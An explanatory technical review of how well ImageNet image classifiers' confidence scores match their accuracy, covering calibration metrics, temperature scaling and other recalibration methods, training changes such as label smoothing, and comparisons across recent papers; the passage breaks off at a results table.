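# Calibration of ImageNet classifiers: progress on familiar data and why calibration remains unsolved in general

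## What calibration means and how it is measured on ImageNet

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. It also gives a probability that the label is correct, such as 80% for "tabby cat". The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% are correct. It is overconfident if its probabilities are higher than its accuracy on average, and underconfident if they are lower. The idea comes from the study of forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days that a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

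Much of the research on calibrating image classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in particular the part of it that a yearly competition adopted as its benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers put it together. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the object in question. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of dog), 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, exactly 50 per class. Most papers use the validation images as their test set, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

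Each image has a single label. The organisers checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found only five labelling errors, but other labels can also be correct for the same image. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, and the classifier gets credit only for the object that the label names. Accuracy on ImageNet therefore means agreement with the label, and calibration measurements use the same definition of a correct prediction.

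### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 84%.

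The formula does not ensure that answers given with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 98% without changing which class ranks first. Two networks can therefore give the same answer for every image and have quite different calibration.

### A strong definition and a weaker one

Write $f(X)$ for the vector of probabilities that the classifier gives to an image $X$, and $Y$ for the true label. In the full sense, a classifier is calibrated if for every vector $p$ that it can output, and every class $k$,

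$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k.$$

Among all images that receive the same list of probabilities, the true labels must occur in exactly those proportions. If the list is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), then 40% of those images belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 30% to the third.

With a thousand classes and 50,000 images this is hopeless to check directly, since hardly any two images receive the same thousand numbers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, asked for less. They looked only at the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $\hat{p}$, and required that

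$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In the ImageNet literature, "calibration" usually means this top-class version. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes it as slightly weaker than the full condition but more practical.

How much this weaker definition matters depends on how the predictions are used. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, describe a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top class and the same confidence, so the top-class definition treats them alike. But the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second, which could well change the treatment. A classifier can satisfy the top-class definition even when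 its probabilities for the other classes are badly wrong.

The top-class version also pools the classes, so overconfidence in one class can cancel out underconfidence in another. Suppose a classifier predicts "Norwich terrier" and "strawberry" equally often, always with 80% confidence, and is right 65% of the time when it predicts the terrier and 95% of the time when it predicts the strawberry. Its accuracy across both classes is 80%, so it counts as calibrated on these predictions. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class, because people always see the confidence together with the predicted label.

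### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Even the top-class condition can only be checked approximately, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual method is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, and one classifier can show both at different levels of confidence, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a handful of images.

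The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and does take the sizes of the bins into account. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, acc their accuracy and conf their average confidence. Take 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

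| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of all predictions | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 4.0 percentage points. This equals the difference between the classifier's average confidence (81%) and its overall accuracy (77%) because the classifier is overconfident in every bin. If the first bin had an accuracy of 0.60 instead of 0.50, that difference would shrink to 2 points, because underconfidence in the first bin would partly cancel overconfidence in the others. The ECE would stay at 4.0 because it adds up the gaps without regard to sign.

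The measured expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. Estimates of ECE can be strongly biased.

A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is accurate. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.1% has an ECE of zero, because whichever class it predicts, it is right on 50 of the 50,000 validation images, which is also 0.1%.

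### Proper scoring rules, and why training should produce calibration

Other measures penalise that useless classifier. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be the case:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that image $i$ received for class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Some authors, Valdenegro-Toro among them, also divide by the number of classes, which on ImageNet changes the figure a thousandfold. The negative log-likelihood looks only at the probability $p_{i,y_i}$ that the classifier gave to the correct class $y_i$:

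$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}.$$

It is zero if the correct class always gets 100%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning penalties that are lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probabilities. For the squared penalty a line of algebra is enough to see why. Suppose an event happens with probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected penalty is

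$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the expected score. Accuracy gives no incentive to report the probability correctly, because a correct answer counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

The same equation shows that a proper score measures two things. If $q$ is the frequency of the event among all cases that received the forecast $p$, then $(p-q)^2$ is a calibration error. The remainder, which statisticians call refinement, is small when the forecaster sorts cases into groups that are nearly certain one way or the other. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) states that every proper score splits in this way. The classifier that gives 0.1% to everything has no calibration error, so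 its whole Brier score of 0.999 is refinement. A perfect classifier scores 0. Combining the two parts makes it hard to track calibration alone. A 2022 post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, co-written by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, advises against using the Brier score as the main summary because it improves whenever accuracy does.

Networks are usually trained by minimising the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this produces calibrated probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version of the argument for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a predictor assigns an event a probability of 80% on some set of inputs, but the event happens on only 70% of them. Changing those predictions to 70% would lower the expected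 loss. If no such change can lower the loss further, every predicted probability must already match the event's frequency among the inputs given that probability. This holds even if the predictions are far from the truth on individual inputs.

A model too rigid to make the adjustment can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues show this for logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. In their example, one class has inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0% to 50% at −1 and to 100% at 1. No S-shaped curve can match those steps, and the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated.

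Large networks are very flexible, but they become miscalibrated because their training data is finite. Training minimises the penalty on the training images, and a big network can classify nearly all of those correctly. Once it has, the easiest way to reduce the penalty further is to scale the logits up. For the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0, doubling them lowers the penalty by about 0.15 when the top class is correct and raises it by about 1.85 when the runner-up is. Doubling therefore lowers the average penalty as long as there are more than about twelve correct answers to each such mistake. This is always the case on the training images, where mistakes have almost disappeared, but not on new images, where perhaps one answer in five is wrong, so the network ends up overconfident.

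Guo and colleagues saw the pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse, which means the network's probabilities worsened as its accuracy improved. They did not claim that the network design choices they linked to miscalibration caused it, but the mechanism fits the curves. It also fits a heuristic explanation from Błasiok and colleagues for why more recent networks are better calibrated. With massive training sets, they suggest, lowering the penalty on the training data is nearly equivalent to lowering it on new data.

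### Familiar images and shifted ones

All these quantities are averages over some population of images, and a calibration figure means little unless the reader knows which population. Test data are in-distribution if they were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. The ImageNet validation images fit this definition about as well as any test data do in practice. Minderer and colleagues split them at random, using 20% to adjust each classifier's confidence and the other 80% to measure calibration, so the two sets differed only by chance.

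Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it is later used on, whether in how the images look or in which classes appear. Four test sets recur in ImageNet research on shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation images at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 consists of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings,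 cartoons and toys. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, chosen because ResNet-50, a common type of classifier, got them wrong.

ImageNet-A excludes any photograph for which either of two ResNet-50 networks gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This filtering partly builds in low accuracy, and high calibration error tends to come with it. Results on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation because natural streams of photographs aren't filtered this way.

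### Why calibration matters for safety

Confidence often determines whether a person reviews a case. Guo et al., Widmann et al. and Minderer et al. all describe a medical setting where a model handles the images it is confident about and a doctor reviews the rest. Suppose a hospital applies that rule to the 1,000 predictions in the table above and refers everything below 90% confidence to a doctor. The 500 predictions at 95% confidence go through without review. At that confidence, about 25 of them should be wrong, but 40 are. Underconfidence is also harmful, though less so, because it sends doctors cases they did not need to see.

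Unreliable confidence could also make people worse at monitoring such systems. The 2022 *Pragmatic AI Safety* post compares a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant, where operators who find the dials unreliable may stop looking at them and miss an important warning. The post offers no experiment to support this analogy, but it is a plausible account of how people treat bad instruments. The post lists calibrated and interpretable uncertainty among its open problems. It also notes the objection that such work helps operators and inspectors without directly removing any hazard from the model.

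In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included calibration in their research agenda, arguing that human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it. They saw room to improve calibration on typical test data, but thought the greater challenge was calibration on test data unlike the training data. They also wanted models that write sentences and paragraphs to state calibrated confidences in their answers.

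## Experiments that rescale the outputs of a trained network

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the outputs of a miscalibrated network without retraining it. Researchers fit a small function on labelled images held out from training (the calibration set), then pass the network's later outputs through that function. The experiments are easy to interpret because the network and the test images stay the same, so any change in calibration error comes from the function.

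### The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on questions with two possible answers. The modern work starts with Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 tested much larger networks on six image datasets and four text datasets and found ECEs that were typically between 4 and 10 points. Their image classifiers included ResNets and DenseNets, whose extra connections between layers make very deep networks trainable. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9 points. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

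The researchers looked for causes of poor calibration by changing one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or more filters to each layer, reduced its errors on CIFAR-100 but raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Designers had meanwhile been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. These results fit the explanation that training inflates the logits of large networks. But the tests of depth, width and weight decay used small CIFAR-100 images, so applying their results to ImageNet is an extrapolation.

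Guo and colleagues split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 25,000 for calibration and 25,000 for testing. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ECE of a 161-layer DenseNet from 6.3 to 2.0 points and that of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5 to 1.9 points.

### How temperature scaling works

The first step is to run the trained network on the calibration images and store the logits. The next is to find the positive number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on those images when the probabilities are

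$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

From then on, the classifier divides the logits of every new image by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

An image with logits of 4, 2 and 1 gets probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 63%, 23% and 14%. At $T = 0.5$ the top probability rises to 98%. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

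Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

The labels determine $T$. Suppose every calibration image had logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the top class was correct for 63% of them, the second for 23% and the third for 14%. The best temperature would then be 2, because it reproduces those frequencies. Real images have many different logits, and no single temperature fits them all. Setting the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives the condition that the best temperature does meet:

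$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is what that average would be if the predicted probabilities were correct. In an overconfident network the right side is too large, and raising $T$ shrinks it until the two sides are equal. Solving this single equation corrects a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, but it does not ensure that confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level, such as 60% or 90%.

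The search is quick. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, or a fraction of a second.

### More flexible functions

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every class, confidence level and image. Other methods let the correction vary with one or more of these.

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it can correct overconfidence in some classes and underconfidence in others. On ImageNet, this requires fitting 2,000 parameters. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class influence the corrected logit of another, which could help with pairs that the network often confuses, but it needs about a million parameters. Dirichlet calibration applies a similar matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities and has about as many parameters.

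Some methods work on the probabilities instead and make no assumption about the shape of the error. Histogram binning sorts past predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the fraction of predictions in its bin that were correct. Isotonic regression also chooses where the bins begin and end, and requires the corrected values to rise with the original ones. Both methods produce step functions, so two nearly equal probabilities can receive quite different corrections. Spline calibration avoids this by fitting a smooth curve.

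With many classes, the usual procedure is to correct each class's probability separately and then rescale the results so that they add up to one, which can change the prediction. Suppose an image gets 45% for "wolf" and 40% for "husky". If only 35% of the images in the wolf bin containing 45% were wolves, and 42% of the images in the husky bin containing 40% were huskies, the prediction changes from "wolf" to "husky".

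Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. This makes it more flexible than temperature scaling alone, while still keeping the order of the classes. Per-input methods calculate a separate temperature for each image from its logits.

Order-preserving maps apply one increasing curve to every logit, which keeps the ranking of the classes the same. DIAG, a 2020 method by Amir Rahimi and colleagues, learns a slope that is always positive and integrates it numerically, which is slow. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) proposed a faster alternative, InvLT, which uses an ordinary small network as the curve and a second network trained to invert it. A continuous curve that can be inverted must either always rise or always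 fall, and a falling one would fit the labels badly.

A curve can lower the probability of low-scoring classes without changing the odds between the top two, which a temperature can't do. Suppose an image has logits of 8 and 6 for two classes and 0 for the other 998. The softmax gives 68% to the first class, 9% to the second and 23% to all the others together. If the label is almost never among those 998, most of the 23% belongs on the first two. A temperature of 0.5 nearly eliminates the 23%, but it also raises the first class to 98% and its odds against the second from 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A curve that leaves 8 and 6 unchanged and lowers 0 to −3 gives 87%, 12% and 1%, and the odds stay at 7 to 1.

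### A comparison on ImageNet from December 2026

Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, combined a curve with a correction for each image. They did so because, among CIFAR-100 images whose top logit was between 10 and 11, the classifier was overconfident by 18 points on the half where the second-highest logit was close and by only 4 points on the other half. A method that applies the same curve to every image has to treat both halves alike.

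Their function turns a logit $u$ into

$$\alpha\,\bigl(u + h(u; v)\bigr),$$

where $v$ holds the image's two largest probabilities, $\alpha$ is a positive constant set by hand and $h$ is a small network. They limit the slope of $h$ in $u$ to at most 0.99 in either direction. If one logit is larger than another by some amount, $h$ can take away at most 99% of the difference, so the order of the classes can't change.

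They compared this with twelve other methods on a ResNet-152, using 25,000 calibration images and averaging over ten random seeds. The main results were:

| Method | ECE (points) | Negative log-likelihood | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 12.8 | 0.869 | |
| Dirichlet calibration | 5.6 | 0.760 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 4.8 | 0.833 | Yes |
| Histogram binning | 4.5 | 2.390 | Yes |
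| Matrix scaling | 4.4 | 0.735 | Yes |
| Temperature scaling | 4.0 | 0.741 | No |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.0 | 0.741 | No |
| Per-input temperature | 3.9 | 0.736 | No |
| Isotonic regression | 3.3 | 1.462 | Yes |
| Splines | 1.8 | 0.711 | Yes |
| DIAG | 0.45 | 0.669 | Only through numerical error |
| InvLT | 0.41 | 0.668 | In principle |
| Zhan and Shen's method | 0.39 | 0.668 | No |

Temperature scaling removed more than two thirds of the error, and the order-preserving curves removed nearly all of it. The differences among the three curves are too small to be meaningful, since each curve's result varied by around 0.1 points between seeds. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would, by chance, show a measured ECE of a few tenths of a point on 25,000 test images.

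Histogram binning raised the test error from 17.7% to 19.9%. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both had a much lower ECE than the uncorrected network but a far worse negative log-likelihood. The likely cause is that the calibration set has only about 25 images per class, so the step functions they fit often assign a probability near zero to the correct class. ECE does not capture this because it is calculated only from the predicted class.

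Giving each image its own temperature hardly helped. Zhan and Shen varied how much information about the image this method received, and its ECE stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 points. They infer that the method is weak because it divides all of an image's logits by the same number. Their own adjustment for each image, which helped on CIFAR-100, made no clear difference on ImageNet either. Rescaling the logits nonlinearly did help on ImageNet.

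The gains are also mostly limited to the top class. Zhan and Shen computed a class-wise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling reduced it from 0.039 to 0.024 points, and their own method brought it only slightly lower, to 0.023. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, which keeps the figures small and can hide errors in the few that matter.

InvLT also reversed the order of many low-ranked classes in four of the ten runs, because its curve fell over a range that contained between 32% and 55% of all test logits. The leading logits were far above that range, so the predicted classes did not change, and these four runs had ECEs as low as the others. Anyone who relied on the order of the low-ranked classes would have got wrong answers and could not have detected the problem from accuracy or ECE.

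#### Was the network overconfident or underconfident?

Zhan and Shen do not state whether the uncorrected ImageNet network was overconfident or underconfident. Its ECE is 12.8 points whether measured with equal-width bins, equal-size bins or no bins, which suggests that it erred in the same direction at nearly every confidence level. If so, given its accuracy of 82.3%, its average confidence was either about 95% or about 69%.

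Zhan and Shen's choice of $\alpha$ weakly suggests underconfidence on ImageNet. They set $\alpha$ to 4 there and remark that a value of 1 would leave little room to sharpen an underconfident classifier. But they also chose a value above 1 for their CIFAR networks, which were overconfident, setting $\alpha$ to 2. The experiment shows that recalibration can remove a large error, but it doesn't establish whether that error was the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described.

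The network also had more than twice the ECE of the 2017 network, although both are called ResNet-152. The number of bins does not explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues also measured 12.8 points with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used. Calibration evidently depends on how a network was trained as well as on its design.

### Flexibility and the size of the calibration set

Guo and colleagues concluded that simple functions correct miscalibration best. In their ImageNet tests, vector scaling left a calibration error of 2.2 points on both networks, slightly worse than temperature scaling, and matrix scaling did not converge. They found that the multipliers fitted by vector scaling were nearly identical across classes, so allowing a separate one for each class made little difference.

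The success of the order-preserving curves is consistent with this, because a method's performance depends on how many images inform each fitted number. Zhao and colleagues fitted the methods to the ResNet-152 with three sizes of calibration set. Without recalibration, the network's ECE was again 12.8 points.

| Method | ECE with 500 images | ECE with 5,000 images | ECE with 25,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
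| Vector scaling | 43.4 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 33.5 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 13.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Splines | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| DIAG | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| InvLT | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 500 images, vector scaling made the network far worse. At least half of the 1,000 classes have no example in a set that small. Lowering the offset of such a class further always improves the fit a little, but the classifier then performs badly when the class does appear. With 25,000 images, about 25 per class, vector scaling becomes useful, though it is still worse than methods that treat all classes alike.

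Ensemble temperature scaling performed almost the same whether it was fitted on 500 images or 25,000, because it has few parameters.

InvLT avoids most of this trade-off because all classes share its curve. The version for 500 images has only about 100 adjustable numbers in its curve, and 1,000 logits from each image pass through it. But a shared curve can't correct an error specific to one class, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

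Zhao and colleagues write in their main text that they chose each method's settings on the calibration set, but in their appendix they write that they chose the settings with the lowest ECE on the test images. Choosing on the test images makes the results look better than they should for every method with settings to choose, including their own, but doesn't help isotonic regression, vector scaling or the two simple temperature methods. This could easily explain the gap between InvLT and DIAG, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.4 and 2.8 points.

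Their results for plain temperature scaling are also odd. Its ECE was 4.9 points with 500 images, 2.8 with 5,000 and 6.9 with 25,000, where the standard deviation between seeds was 5.6 points. More data should make a single fitted number more stable, so the search for $T$ probably failed in some runs. Zhan and Shen, who both also worked on the InvLT paper, later got a more believable 4.0 points for the same design with 25,000 images, with a variation of only 0.2. The ECE of Dirichlet calibration instead rose between the two papers, from 2.7 to 5.6 points, so how a method is implemented can matter as much as which method is chosen.

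### Results on other networks

Temperature scaling sometimes leaves less error than it did on that ResNet-152. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) tested five ImageNet classifiers in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. Two were vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ECEs ranged from 2.1 to 5.8 points before temperature scaling and from 1.9 to 3.3 after it. Isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on two of the networks and worse on three, so its advantage in Zhan and Shen's table does not hold for every network.

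Their own method fits two numbers instead of one. For each image it calculates $q$, the share of calibration images whose confidence is no higher, and then uses the temperature

$$T = a(1 - q) + b.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, the least confident images get a temperature of about 1.5 and the most confident get 1. This correction reduced the ECE to between 1.1 and 2.5 points on the five networks without changing any predictions. Replacing the straight line with one that bends at several points barely helped on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. A line with ten segments gave an ECE of 2.25 points, compared with 2.26 for the straight line, and did slightly worse when the classes were very unequal in size.

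Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, changed the objective used to fit the function and left its shape open. Proper scoring rules compare each prediction with a single label. Even if the true probability of a class is 70%, the label only marks that class as correct or incorrect, and a flexible function can start to fit these individual outcomes. Huang and colleagues instead sort the probabilities of every class on every image into one list and move a window of 200 neighbouring probabilities along it. In each window, they compare the average probability with the share of probabilities whose class was the image's true label, and penalise the difference. They then choose among several order-preserving functions by their performance on the calibration data.

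They tested this on 15 trained networks, four of them for ImageNet, against 20 other methods. Averaged over the 15 networks, their method left 21% of the original ECE, Splines and DIAG each left 27%, and temperature scaling left 39%. These averages include much easier tasks than ImageNet, but they also show that curves reduced ECE more than a single temperature did, though by a smaller margin than on Zhan and Shen's network.

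The improvement looks far larger on Huang and colleagues' class-wise measures. On an ImageNet ResNet-152, their method reduced one of these from 3.6 points to 0.2, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 2.1. But when they replaced their new penalty with the ordinary negative log-likelihood or the Brier score and changed nothing else, the results on all four ImageNet networks were identical to the precision they report. The new penalty therefore can't be the reason for this gain.

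They also selected one version of their method for the top-class measures, another for the class-wise ones and a third for the negative log-likelihood. The class-wise results might come from functions that push all probabilities towards 0.1%, which would make the calibration error small but the probabilities useless. The published scores do not rule this out or show that any single version does well on every measure.

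All of these comparisons come from researchers proposing a method, and in each one their own method had the best average or ranked first on ImageNet. The results for DIAG are more persuasive than most because three groups tested it as a competitor to their own methods and it did well each time, although two of those groups share members.

### One pool of images

The low calibration errors in these experiments all depend on fitting and testing the rescaling on images from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test images share a distribution. In their ImageNet experiment, the calibration and test images are two halves of one validation set. Huang and colleagues likewise divided the outputs for existing test images into one part for fitting and one for evaluation, so in both experiments the two parts differ only by chance.

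A random split is a good test of whether a function has overfitted its calibration set, and it allowed Zhao and colleagues to detect the failure of vector scaling with 500 images. However, it doesn't test the function on photographs from other sources. Zhao and colleagues warn that recalibration could create a false sense of reliability if the calibration set does not represent the data a system receives in use. Other researchers have since measured the calibration of temperature-scaled classifiers on shifted images and designed recalibration methods for such images.

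A temperature that is right for one set of images can be wrong for another. If the top class is correct for 63% of the calibration images with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence for them. In another collection, the top class might be correct for only half of the images with the same logits. The classifier's confidence would still be 63%, and finding the error would require new labels.

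## Experiments that change how networks are trained, adapted or combined

Post-hoc recalibration doesn't change the network. Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training, or reduce it by averaging several networks. Most experiments train the same network with and without one change and compare the two ECEs. If the ECEs differ by more than they usually vary between training runs, the change caused the difference.

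### Four changes to training

Ordinary training keeps pushing the logits up on images that the network already classifies correctly. Label smoothing stops this by changing the target. The target for class $k$ becomes

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target is 90.01% for the labelled class and 0.01% for each of the rest. The network meets this target when the correct logit is about 9.1 higher than all the others, and a larger lead makes the loss worse.

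Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained an Inception-v4 network on ImageNet with and without label smoothing. Its accuracy was 80.9% either way, but label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the ECE from 7.1 to 3.5 points. They had not tuned $\alpha$ much, so a different value might have done better.

Entropy regularisation keeps the original target and rewards the network for spreading its probabilities out. The loss on an image with label $y$ is

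$$-\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares such losses on shifted images and reports that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 works well across tasks. With that value and 1,000 classes, the loss on a training image is lowest at a confidence of about 97%.

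Mixup changes the images too. It blends each training image $x_i$ with another one, $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Mixup draws the share $\lambda$ from a Beta$(a,a)$ distribution. If a blend is 70% tabby cat and 30% desk, the loss is lowest when the network gives those two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%. With $a = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely and the larger share averages 75%, so few targets are near 100%. Test images are not blended, but the network tends to be less confident on them too. Rahaman and Thiery found in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) that networks trained with mixup are typically underconfident.

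*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) quotes another group's ECE measurements for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which were 3.2 points with mixup, 2.9 with entropy regularisation and 1.8 with label smoothing. The paper doesn't quote a figure for a plain ResNet-50 from the same experiments, so we can rank the three methods but can't tell how much each one helped.

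Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class:

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the factor is 0.125 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%, and only 0.001 at 90%. The loss therefore barely falls when the network becomes more confident about images it already classifies well.

Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. If one of two classes is correct 90% of the time and $\gamma = 3$, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of only about 65%. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) proved that focal loss amounts to raising the network's confidence with a fixed function and then applying a proper loss to the result. Training calibrates the raised probabilities on the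 training images, which leaves the network's actual outputs underconfident there. Networks are more overconfident on new images than on training images, which partly offsets this underconfidence.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports better calibration with focal loss than with cross-entropy, label smoothing or the Brier score. The evidence comes mainly from small images and text, and the effect of focal loss on ECE at ImageNet scale is not well established.

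### Do the gains survive temperature scaling?

Anyone with a calibration set can recalibrate a plain network, so a new training method is worth using for calibration only if it still helps after temperature scaling is applied to both networks. On ImageNet, Müller and colleagues reduced the plain network's ECE to 2.2 points with a temperature of 1.4, better than the 3.5 points they got from label smoothing. They did not report the smoothed network's ECE after temperature scaling.

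Wang, Feng and Zhang made the full comparison in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, using three datasets of small images and one of newsgroup posts. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Plain: before | Plain: after | Label smoothing: before | Label smoothing: after | Focal loss: before | Focal loss: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
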